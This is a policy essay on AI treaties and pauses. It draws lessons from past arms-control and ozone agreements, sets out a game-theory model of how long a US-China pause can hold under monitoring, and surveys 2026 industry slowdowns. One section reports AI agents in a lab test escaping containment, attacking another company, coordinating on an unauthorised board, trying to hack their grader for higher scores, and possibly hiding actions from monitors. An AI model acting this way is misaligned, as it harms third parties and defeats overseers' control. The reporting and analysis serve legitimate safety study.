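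Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) quoted DiNanno as saying that "a bilateral treaty with only one nuclear power is simply inappropriate". Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentions reports of an informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington had turned down the Russian offer.

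At their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump, Xi and Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no date for it and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). China has always refused three-way cuts because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two.

China's growing arsenal helped end two agreements that China had never joined. A treaty on AI between the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country's developers began to catch up. New START also shows the danger of an expiry date, since Trump could let it end without withdrawing, by not agreeing to a replacement.

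### Why nobody leaves the Montreal Protocol

By contrast, no country has ever withdrawn from the 1987 Montreal Protocol on ozone-destroying chemicals, according to Finke. The United States joined early, after the Senate approved it 83–0.

American officials had estimated that the Montreal Protocol's cuts to ozone-depleting chemicals would be worth making even if no other country joined, mainly because they would prevent skin cancers. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals, also expected to sell the substitutes. The protocol required members to stop trading the controlled chemicals with countries that had not joined, and later to stop importing products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country that exported electronics or air conditioners could therefore lose its best customers by refusing to join. Poorer countries received money to help them switch to substitutes.

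These incentives still worked in 2022, when the Senate was much more divided. It voted 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour, to approve an amendment on refrigerants that warm the climate. American manufacturers had lobbied for the amendment because they had invested in the replacements and because it would eventually restrict trade with countries that stayed out.

| Agreement | Could the others reach the goal without the United States? | Did members gain by complying alone? | Did outsiders pay a price? | What happened? |
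|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto | No | A little | No | It took effect, but world emissions rose |
| Paris | Only partly | Somewhat, for instance through cleaner air | Very little | Almost everyone else stayed |
| Test ban | No | Not if rivals tested | A test would invite rivals to test too | It never took effect, but countries mostly obeyed it |
| Missile defence, intermediate-range missiles, New START | No, since the United States was one of two main parties | No | No | All three ended |
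| Montreal | Probably not | Yes | Yes, they lost trade | The United States never left |

A treaty can survive without the United States if its members benefit from their own compliance, whatever the United States does. Otherwise, the members need a way to put countries that leave or stay out at a disadvantage. The nuclear treaties had neither feature. They lasted for decades because both governments thought the limits served their interests, and they ended when one or both changed their minds.

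### What this means for AI

Rules on the use of AI resemble the Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. If a government stops its police from relying on an inaccurate face-recognition system, its citizens are safer whether or not American police use one. The Council of Europe's convention can therefore take effect and do some good without the United States. Countries that stay outside can also lose market access, which gives them a reason to join. Such rules could survive American hostility, though tariffs might weaken them.

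Limits on frontier development are more like the nuclear treaties. If Britain, France, Japan and Canada banned training runs above 10^26 FLOP but the United States did not, most of the leading developers would carry on in California. The ban would protect people in the four countries only from an accident at home, so they would face almost the same danger as before.

If the United States and China both joined a treaty and the United States then left, China would have a strong reason to leave too. As in the LessWrong essay's game, holding back alone would be worse for China than racing, even if its leaders sincerely feared superintelligence.

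A trade penalty like the Montreal Protocol's would help the United States and China keep most other countries in an AI treaty. Several treaty proposals would let only members buy advanced AI chips, which would be a serious loss for a country that wanted to build its own frontier models. But the penalty would do much less to keep the United States in, because American companies design most of those chips.

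An informal limit on AI could be useful for a while, but it would be safer with chip counts and inspections behind it. The test ban held for decades without being in force, so the two countries might keep an informal limit on AI too, each holding back because it expected the other to respond. The United States might even like this arrangement, since it would preserve its lead, as the end of testing preserved its lead in test data. But a training run is easier to hide than a nuclear explosion. Cheating could also matter more, because a single nuclear test does not decide a war, but a few months of secret progress during a takeoff might decide who leads for good.

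### How should an AI treaty end?

Treaties usually have rules for a member that wants to leave early, but not for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose. Finke surveyed eight, including the Paris Agreement, the original START treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and found that none set out criteria for ending the whole agreement. For most of them this does little harm, since there is little pressure to make biological weapons legal again, for example. But under an AI limit, companies would want to resume work and patients might be waiting for treatments, so governments would need to know what would count as safe enough to lift it.

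Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed a limit on training compute, and that no signatory can switch off another's chips. He judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by whether they track the real danger, leave governments enough freedom, are easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties. He gives the most weight to tracking the danger, and none of the conditions does well on all four standards.

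A fixed end date for the treaty is easy to verify, but AI might still be unsafe on that date. Developers who expected the treaty to lapse could also spend its last years preparing to race. Waiting for experts to agree that AI is safe would track the danger better, but governments might not accept the experts' judgement. Counting AI accidents is simple, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause a few on purpose, and a period without accidents under the limit would not prove that AI was safe without it.

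His recommendation combines several of these. The limit would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the treaty for two more years or end it.

Finke borrows this approach from the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments did not know enough to set limits, so they signed a convention that mostly committed them to research, and they added binding limits in Montreal two years later. Because AI develops much faster, he would impose the limits immediately and put off only the conditions for relaxing them.

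This plan accounts sensibly for scientific uncertainty but less so for American politics. Presidential terms last four years, so any five-year treaty spans at least one inauguration. A treaty that began in mid-2027 would expire in mid-2032, during a presidential election campaign. A government that wanted to race could then refuse to extend it, as happened with the limits in New START. A safer rule would keep the limit in place until the parties agreed to relax it. Governments would be more reluctant to sign that, since one country could hold everyone else to the limit for decades.

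#### How much notice should a leaver give?

Finke would let a country leave after extraordinary events if it gave four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that has enough chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. According to Epoch AI figures that he cites, the fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale frontier data centre is 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier facility took about four months. A four-month notice period would let a member resume training by the time the outsider was ready, and so stay ahead.

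Four months' notice is fairly short for a treaty. Finke cites a study of 86 international agreements in which only about 28 per cent had notice periods of four months or less. If no outsider could build frontier AI, he would leave out the exit clause.

By this reasoning, a member that leaves because of an outsider is protected. The members that stay have much less protection when the United States or China leaves, because those countries already have the data centres and could finish a large training run within weeks. Four months' notice would help the remaining members only if the departing country kept to the limit until the notice period ended, and Finke accepts that the country's main reason to do so would be its reputation.

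Scher and colleagues would require 12 months before a country could leave, during which it would have to help the others make sure that it could not build dangerous AI afterward. It would also give up its right to AI infrastructure, and the others could act against it if it tried to build any. These terms would protect the remaining members far better, but it is hard to imagine 67 senators voting for them.

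Making a treaty too hard to leave is also risky. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention while running a large secret weapons programme, which President Yeltsin admitted in 1992. If leaving an AI treaty meant a country had to give up all its data centres, leaders who had lost faith in the treaty might prefer to stay in and cheat. When a country announces its departure, the other members at least know they have a problem.

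### Outlasting a change of government

The Senate could make an AI treaty harder to abandon by approving it on the condition that no president withdraws without the Senate's consent. A December 2023 law similarly forbids the president to leave NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Nobody has tested that law in court, so a similar condition on an AI treaty might not stop a determined president, but it would give companies and allies a reason to sue and members of Congress a reason to object.

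Congress could also write the treaty's limits into ordinary law. American companies would then have to obey them even after a president left the treaty, until Congress repealed the law. But a president might not enforce it. In January 2025, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce a law against the video app TikTok, although Congress had passed it with large majorities and the Supreme Court had upheld it. Enforcement would depend less on the president if the law let citizens or states sue companies that exceeded the limits.

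The treaty could also plan for the kinds of changes that ended earlier treaties. Inspections should last as long as the limits do, whereas those for intermediate-range missiles ended before the limits did. If a new country approaches the frontier, the treaty could require members to meet and adjust the terms before anyone may leave. Negotiators could also design the treaty so that American businesses would lose something if the United States left. A company that sold audited models in every member country might lobby to stay in, as the makers of cooling gases did.

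Rejoining a treaty is a weaker safeguard for AI than for the climate. A future president could return to the UN climate convention within 90 days and to the Paris Agreement 30 days after that. Just Security's writers think the Senate's 1992 consent would still be valid, though a Republican bill from January 2026, the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026*, would require a new Senate vote. But AI develops much faster than the climate changes. After a four-year US absence, the AI development that a treaty was meant to limit might already have happened.

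## How long could a pause agreed by the United States and China hold?

A pause in AI development could become harder to keep even if neither government changed its mind. Both countries would probably keep building data centres, so a country that secretly broke the agreement in its third year would have far more computing power to use than in its first. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, works out how long a pause between two rivals could hold as computing power grows. In its main example, the pause could hold for about 19 months.

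That number is too uncertain to plan around. It rests on guesses about how much governments value winning and surviving, and different guesses give anything from no agreement to a pause of more than two and a half years. The explanation for why the pause ends is more reliable, and it matters for any proposal for a long pause, including the five-year one in Plan A.

### A leader and a follower

Gan models two countries, a leader and a follower, which are adequate stand-ins for the United States and China. He measures their AI capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. Takeoff is the move from 0 to 1, which takes the leader 18 months at full speed.

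The amount of compute, *K*, doubles every six months. With time *t* in months:

*K*(*t*) = *K*₀ × 2^(*t*/6)

The leader's capability, *F*, rises each month by

d*F*/d*t* = *θ* × 10^*F* × √(*xK*)

Here *x* is the share of compute used to make models more capable, which is half at full speed, and *θ* is a constant set so that takeoff lasts 18 months. The term 10^*F* represents how much AI speeds up AI research, so the same chips produce progress ten times as fast at the end of takeoff as at the start. The square root represents diminishing returns, so quadrupling the compute only doubles the pace. The leader needs about 15 months to cover the first half of the scale and about three to cover the rest.

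The follower's capability, *F*_B, rises by

d*F*_B/d*t* = *a* × 2^(*t*/12) × 10^*F*_B + *δ* × (*F* − *F*_B)

The part before the plus sign is the follower's own research, and *a* sets its initial speed. The part after it is *diffusion*, which is what the follower learns from the leader's work. Each month, diffusion closes a fixed share, *δ*, of the remaining gap, about 10.6 per cent in the main example. It stops when the follower catches up, because nothing is left to copy.

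Gan also gives each month of development some chance of catastrophe. This chance rises when models are more capable and when developers are training stronger ones quickly, and safety research lowers it. A full-speed takeoff has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe even if only the leader attempts it. Three-quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, the second half of the scale.

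### What would a pause by one country cost?

The follower starts six months behind. If the leader stops completely, diffusion from the leader at first closes the gap by about 10.6 per cent a month and the follower's own research by about 2.4 per cent, so 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from the leader. As the gap narrows, there is less to copy, and the follower has to close the last part of the gap mostly through its own research. It takes 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.

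A simpler version of the model, in which the follower's own research runs at constant speed, shows where the extra time comes from. The catch-up time is

*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

where *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment the leader stops. If diffusion provides about four times as much progress as own research, the follower needs twice as long as its original lag. If it provides almost none, the follower needs only about as long as the lag itself.

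This may explain most of the difference between Gan's 12 months and the estimate by Scher and colleagues that an American pause might gain around six. Gan's model also gives six months if Chinese developers learn almost nothing from American ones and keep pace through their own research. If they depend heavily on American work, China would take longer to catch up during a pause.

The model cannot show which is true, because the 12 months is an input Gan chose. He took the figure from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of tentative proposals for domestic regulation, and calculated how much diffusion it would require. Nobody has measured the resulting 81 per cent. The same source puts the lead at four to eight months. In the simpler version of the model, a four-month lead would imply that 94 per cent of the follower's progress came from diffusion, and an eight-month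 lead 58 per cent.

Even a 12-month pause would use up the whole American lead. But if the leader spent the pause on safety research, the chance of catastrophe from either country would fall from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. This assumes that whichever country finishes takeoff first can end the danger from the other, perhaps by some defensive intervention. If the follower completes its takeoff anyway, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent.

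The leader could also slow down without stopping. Gan calculates that it could stay ahead while using as little as 0.86 per cent of its compute for capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed. But its lead would shrink to almost nothing, leaving it no time to respond to a surprise.

Some domestic safety rules make a catastrophe more likely in the model. One is a ceiling on monthly risk, which makes the leader slow down whenever its research becomes too dangerous. The ceiling lowers the leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 per cent to 65, but it raises the chance of a catastrophe from either country from 80 per cent to 97. This is because it slows the leader mostly near the end of takeoff, when the follower can catch up with equally dangerous systems and fewer precautions. A rule that spreads the delay over the whole takeoff and requires more safety research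 lowers the chance of a catastrophe from either country to 41 per cent.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes an even weaker case for pausing alone. It calculates a country's security as the country's own capability minus a multiple of its rival's, so a country that pauses while its rival continues always becomes less secure. The formula gives no weight to surviving the race, which is the main purpose of a pause. A government that thought this way would still have a reason to prefer a mutual pause if it cared more about falling behind than getting ahead.

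### Why would both countries agree, and why would both cheat?

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same and both can continue safety research. In Gan's model, surviving is worth 1 to a country and sole control of the most advanced AI is worth another 4. The countries split that 4 equally if both pause or both advance their AI. Advancing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and pausing subtracts 0.2. The chance of catastrophe is 10 per cent if both pause, 20 per cent if one advances and 40 per cent if both do.

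| Outcome for a country | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the other doesn't respond | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

The United States and China would face a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gets 1.5 if both pause instead of racing, but either would do better by advancing in secret (a *breakout*) while the other pauses. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own development and both get 1.0. Its threat to restart is believable because it would get only 0.6 by waiting. The time the other country has to act before the breakout becomes decisive is its *response window*.

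If the chance of discovery within that window is *q*, a country that cheats can expect 3.2 − 2.2*q*, and a country that complies gets 2.5. Complying is therefore better than cheating once *q* exceeds about 32 per cent.

That standard is surprisingly low, and a government might not want to rely on it. The other 68 per cent of attempted breakouts would succeed, so the pause would be safe only against a government that calculated the odds as Gan's players do. Leaders who were overconfident, or who valued winning more than he assumes, might still attempt a breakout.

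Better monitoring costs more. If a programme detects a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, it will find one within *w* months with probability 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that probability to reach 32 per cent, *m* must be at least 0.383/*w*, so halving the window doubles the monitoring required. Gan sets each country's monitoring cost at 27*m*. Since a country gains only 1.5 from the pause, it will accept an *m* of at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. At that rate, finding a breakout takes 18 months on average.

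An agreement can hold only while the monitoring needed to deter a breakout costs no more than either country gains from pausing. With these numbers, that requires a response window of at least 6.89 months. If the window is shorter, both governments would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Even with a 12-month window, the most monitoring they would pay for would give a 49 per cent chance of discovering a breakout in time, so about half of attempts would succeed.

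### Why does the time run out?

Both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause. After two years, each has 16 times as much compute as at the start, so a secret research programme would run four times as fast. The visible gap in capability has not changed, but the trailing country could close it much sooner.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff from pausing, after monitoring costs |
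|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so pausing is still slightly better at month 18 but clearly worse at month 24. The catch-up time passes the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, inspectors could still deter cheating, but the inspections needed would make pausing worse than racing for both governments. The pause could therefore end even if neither government violated it.

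A treaty that set inspectors a fixed deadline for detecting any breakout could also fail without anyone noticing. A one-year deadline would be just about adequate on the first day of the pause. By month 12, a follower could overtake the leader in less than nine months, so inspectors who took ten months would meet the deadline and still be too late. The deadline would have to get shorter as the pause went on.

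### What would make a pause last longer?

| Change to the main example | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research | 25.5 |

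Cheaper monitoring makes the largest difference to how long a pause can hold. In Gan's example of a 36-month pause, halving the cost of monitoring would add about a year, so the pause can hold until month 31.8. At that point, the follower would have too little time to catch up before the leader restarted on schedule, so a breakout would not succeed. This is a strong argument for funding research on inspection methods now.

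A quick response matters almost as much. The main example assumes that the leader restarts as soon as it discovers a breakout, but officials would first have to decide whether the evidence was good enough and then get laboratories back to full speed. The dispute over China's alleged nuclear test in 2020 is still unresolved, so two months may be optimistic.

A treaty term requiring equal safety research would make the pause more valuable to both countries. In the main example, the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader. If the treaty required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, and inspectors verified this, the chance of catastrophe during and after a 36-month pause would fall by about a third. Gan applies this reduction to the 10 per cent risk in his table of payoffs, lowering it to 6.8 per cent. Pausing is then worth 2.6 instead of 2.5, which makes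 cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The critical window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the pause can hold until month 25.5. The benefit disappears if the extra inspections raise monitoring costs by more than about 27 per cent.

Gan's equations also imply, although he doesn't calculate this, that the follower's catch-up time would stay at 12 months if the treaty stopped both countries from adding compute. The MIRI draft's clause on limiting chip production may therefore matter more for a long pause than it appears to. It would also be one of the most expensive clauses, because people use the same chips for ordinary AI services, which both plans are meant to preserve.

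A harsher penalty would also help. In the model, a country that gets caught only returns to the race. Suppose it ended up with 0 instead of 1.0, for example because the other country disabled its data centres. A 22 per cent chance of discovery would then be enough to deter it, the critical window would fall to about 4.4 months, and the pause could hold until about month 30. But the other country would have to be willing to carry out the threat, and a country that expected to lose its data centres might retaliate.

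### Could Plan A's pause last five years?

In Gan's main example, a pause would hold for less than a third of the time Plan A requires. Even if monitoring cost half as much, a five-year pause would last only about three years under his equations. He presents this as a test that Plan A, or any similar agreement, has to pass.

Plan A differs from his example in ways that mostly make the test harder. His pause begins at the start of takeoff, while Plan A's begins when AI matches the best human experts. In the model, the same chips do research almost ten times as fast at that later point, so a secret programme could make much more progress before being found.

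The two countries would probably also be more evenly matched by then, after several years of open research under a shared ceiling. If they were equal, any secret advance would immediately put the cheating country ahead. The length of the response window would then depend on how large a lead would be decisive. Gan measures the size of that lead by the progress a country makes in the first months of a full-speed takeoff.

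| Progress needed for a decisive lead | Last month in which the pause can hold |
|---|---|
| 6 months | It cannot begin |
| 9 months | 5.7 |
| 12 months | 12.4 |
| 18 months | 22.8 |

Plan A has some advantages that these numbers don't include. Open research and licensed data centres could make monitoring much cheaper than Gan assumes, and the threat to a cheating country's data centres could deter breakouts. Openness would also help a follower copy the leader faster, but this does little harm if the countries have nothing left to learn from each other.

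A five-year pause could probably hold only with several of these measures at once, including some limit on new chips. The plan's supporters could reasonably reply that governments would renew the terms as they went along. Gan's game covers one decision at a time and leaves out renewals, which often make cooperation easier because each side has more to lose by ending it.

### Which conclusions depend on the numbers?

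*Agreements Have a Clock* is one economist's paper, and nobody else appears to have tested it yet. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of it himself. Several of his inputs, including the 18-month takeoff and the 75 per cent risk, come from the AI Futures Project, which also wrote Plan A. The model can therefore be used to test whether Plan A is consistent with that group's expectations, but it is not independent evidence that takeoff will happen this way.

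The payoffs are even less certain. Gan acknowledges that he had no evidence to guide the values he gives to survival and control. If the leader would win 55 per cent of control in a race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from pausing, and the last month falls from 18.9 to 10.8. At 60 per cent it falls to 2.9. China could therefore be a less reliable partner if the American lead were large enough to make the United States confident.

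Gan also assumes that China would always have 12 months to respond if the United States secretly advanced, although American compute would be growing too. If that window shrinks in the same way, and 12 months of full-speed progress gives the United States a decisive advantage, the last month in which the pause could hold falls to 12.4. The main result still holds only if the United States would need at least 15.5 months of full-speed progress to gain that advantage.

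The most awkward result is that a pause can fail because racing is too dangerous. The game assumes a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe for a pause and 40 per cent for a race, but the rest of the model puts them at 2.3 and 80 per cent for a 36-month pause. When Gan uses the model's own figures, the leader would rather keep waiting than race in response to a breakout. The follower knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. After 6.1 months of safety research, racing is safe enough for the leader's threat to be believable, and the pause can then hold until month 10.4. If Gan instead lowers the risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75 to 25 per cent, the pause is worth so little that it can hold only until month 0.1.

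A higher risk gives both countries a better reason to sign, but it also makes each more reluctant to restart if the other cheats, so its effect on an agreement is less simple than the LessWrong essay's game might suggest. A penalty that did not involve racing, such as sanctions or disabling data centres, would avoid that reluctance.

It is also unclear how much a successful breakout would achieve. In one of Gan's simulations, the follower breaks out at the start of the pause and overtakes the leader, who does nothing for 36 months. The leader then restarts with its much larger stock of compute and still finishes takeoff first, in month 39.6. The follower's breakout is therefore decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it gives a military advantage. If all that matters is who finishes takeoff first, the United States would have much less to fear from Chinese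 cheating than the main example suggests.

The model simplifies monitoring by assuming that every finding is true and public, so inspectors never raise a false alarm and governments never argue about the evidence. It also includes only the money and effort that monitoring takes. It leaves out the danger, emphasised by Coe and Vaynman, that inspections reveal military secrets, which could be the larger drawback for both governments.

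The direction of the effects stays the same throughout. As long as compute keeps growing and both countries' models stay frozen, a follower's catch-up time must keep falling, and Gan proves that it eventually falls towards zero. Doubling the length of takeoff to 36 months moves the main date only from 18.9 to 19.1. In every variation where the countries begin with any time to respond, they have less time after two years. Cheaper monitoring and a faster response always help. But how many months a pause could hold, and whether it could begin at all, depend on values that nobody knows.

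### What would a delay in starting talks do?

Earlier models of AI races are mostly about how much safety rivals will give up to win. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) imagined several teams that each choose how careful to be. A team's score is its capability minus its level of precaution, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's level of precaution equals its chance of avoiding disaster.

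Their formulas give the chance of disaster in different races. In one example, two teams each consider the other's success as bad as a disaster. Capability can add up to 2 points to a team's score, and dropping all precautions adds 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, both take full precautions and there is no disaster. If each knows only its own, the chance of disaster is 33 per cent. If both teams know both capabilities, it is 42 per cent, because teams that discover they are close cut corners to win. More teams can also make the race more dangerous. With five teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the chance of disaster is 60 per cent.

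This model does not include calendar time, so a delay in starting talks does no harm unless conditions worsen in the meantime, such as when more developers enter the race, the countries become more hostile, or they learn that they are nearly level.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, dropped one assumption, that the highest score always wins, and let luck matter too. They call a race more "decisive" when a small lead is more likely to bring victory. In their model, if a race is not very decisive, it is safer for both countries to know each other's capabilities than for each to know only its own, because a country that sees it is far behind has little reason to take risks. In a highly decisive race between bitter rivals, it is more dangerous for both to know each other's capabilities.

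Emery-Xu and colleagues' main historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, Soviet and German scientists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the American government could forecast fairly accurately when it would have a bomb and was spending heavily to build one first. Emery-Xu and colleagues keep decisiveness fixed within each race but expect real races to become more decisive as they go on. If AI follows this pattern, an early exchange of information between Washington and Beijing would make the race safer, but the same exchange a few years later could make it more dangerous.

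This seems to conflict with Gan's model, in which more information about the other country is what lets a pause hold. But the countries in his model have agreed to stop and can respond to what they learn, while those in the earlier models can only race. Telling a rival how close the race is, without agreeing on any limit, could be worse than secrecy or a treaty. Exchanging only testing methods, as Bessent expects the two countries to do, would be a safer start.

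The size of the gap matters in several other models. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, models two states that choose between pausing and racing, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe for a state that races and wins. If losing control would be bad enough, both pause out of self-interest. If they are nearly level and fear losing control less, both race. In an intermediate case, the leader pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake.

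In this model, a delay would hurt if China used the time to catch up, and help if leaders became more afraid of losing control. Roussel and colleagues think that fear is growing, and cite expert statements and opinion polls. But the model depends on what presidents believe, which polls of the public don't measure, and Trump's beliefs have changed within weeks.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* also finds that it can be dangerous for the laggard to catch up with the leader. If rivals are only moderately hostile, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When being first is very valuable, the gap between the two determines whether such a pact can prevent a race, so a government that waits too long could miss its chance.

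Delaying an agreement can also put the least careful developers in the lead. *To regulate or not* (2019) models AI development as a race over many rounds, in which developers who ignore safety move faster than those who take precautions. If they move one and a half times as fast, then in ten rounds they do as much work as careful developers do in 15. A late agreement that froze everyone's position would let them keep the lead they gained by ignoring safety.

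In Gan's model, delay before takeoff matters mainly because China could acquire more compute. If China had as much compute as the United States but was still six months behind in capability, it could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12 while the United States was halted. Deterring a breakout would then take about 2.7 times as much monitoring, and a pause could not begin at the original price of monitoring, though it could at half that price. Scher and colleagues also expect monitoring to get harder with delay, as chips spread and more companies make them.

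Delay during takeoff is more serious because most of the danger comes in the last three months of the 18. A pause would have to begin before then to prevent most of it, so talks that started on the first day of such a takeoff would have about 15 months to produce a working pause. The Council of Europe's convention took longer than that to get its first ratification. Delay would not shrink the response window very much, since the window never falls below 9.9 months while both countries race at full speed.

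## What slows the race while there is no treaty?

Without a treaty, companies might still hold back by choice, or national laws might make them. A country with a large enough lead might feel able to slow down, and fear of sabotage by a rival might deter a country from racing ahead. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work, and the US government delayed some of their releases. These pauses and delays lasted days or weeks, and none applied to a Chinese developer.

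### Companies that hold back

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws when about 1,200 of them escaped from their closed environments, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, an analysis by the American law firm Holland & Knight. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board and tried to break into the system that was grading them. They were trying to get a higher score on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), and nobody had told them to attack a real company.

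For two weeks, OpenAI then stopped part of its reinforcement learning, which is a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). In September another of its research models used a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

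During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from their environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut frontier training off from the internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) also reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found other weaknesses earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes.

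OpenAI made both pauses to carry out repairs after an accident, and it decided for itself when to end them. Some staff at several leading laboratories wanted a more lasting slowdown. In July, they signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which stated that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to pace AI progress deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, according to Fortune (2026). They expected competition to keep their employers from slowing down alone.

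On 12 September, Amodei (2026) adopted the employees' phrase in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In 2023 he had seen little point in a pause, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He changed his mind partly because AI was starting to help build its own successors, and partly because of the Hugging Face attack. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk.

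Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access, much like an employee's, so that they could check how it trained its models and whether it kept its promises. Anthropic committed to this immediately.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

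Sam Altman agreed, and said OpenAI would also let evaluators in. Elon Musk supported the essay too, but thought research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Keeping capabilities from the public would do little about a takeoff, which could happen entirely inside the laboratories.

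Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that laboratories already have a strong incentive to correct their models, because nobody will buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. This is a good argument about faults that customers notice, but the Hugging Face attack happened during an internal test, and the victim was another company. Jensen Huang's Nvidia, which would probably sell fewer chips in a slowdown, later signed a White House safety accord that has no provision for slowing down.

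In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that a commercial race is dangerous but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf argued that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, was an odd choice to oversee the race because Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei later conceded part of this, writing in November that self-regulation was not enough because a single careless company could endanger everyone.

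#### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic paused some higher-risk training for several weeks in August, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* describes further steps that its CEO, Amodei, announced on 30 November. Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if its safety work is not good enough by then. It also paused the general release of new frontier models. For the first 14 days after training a new frontier model, it will not use that model for research on later ones.

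Unlike OpenAI's pauses, Anthropic's training delay did not follow an accident. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and that Amodei called these measures experiments rather than permanent commitments.

Six weeks is a modest delay. With a doubling time of four months, a rival that carried on would improve by just over a quarter in that time. A company with a small lead can probably accept this, but a year's delay would be much harder to accept.

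Outsiders also can't check everything inside AI companies yet. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, but thezvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is giving evaluators the full access of an employee. Even a company that has done nothing wrong has trade secrets to protect. If American companies won't open up fully to evaluators they chose themselves, persuading them to admit Chinese inspectors will be much harder.

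### Is it legal for companies to agree on a pace?

A company can slow down whenever it likes, but an agreement between several companies to slow down may be illegal. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including most agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) argues in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a joint pause could be automatically illegal too, because rivals would be agreeing not to develop and release products.

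He considers a scheme that Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and the other developers stop work on similar models. They all resume once they have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. The legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves:

| Form of pause | Legal risk | Would rivals trust it? |
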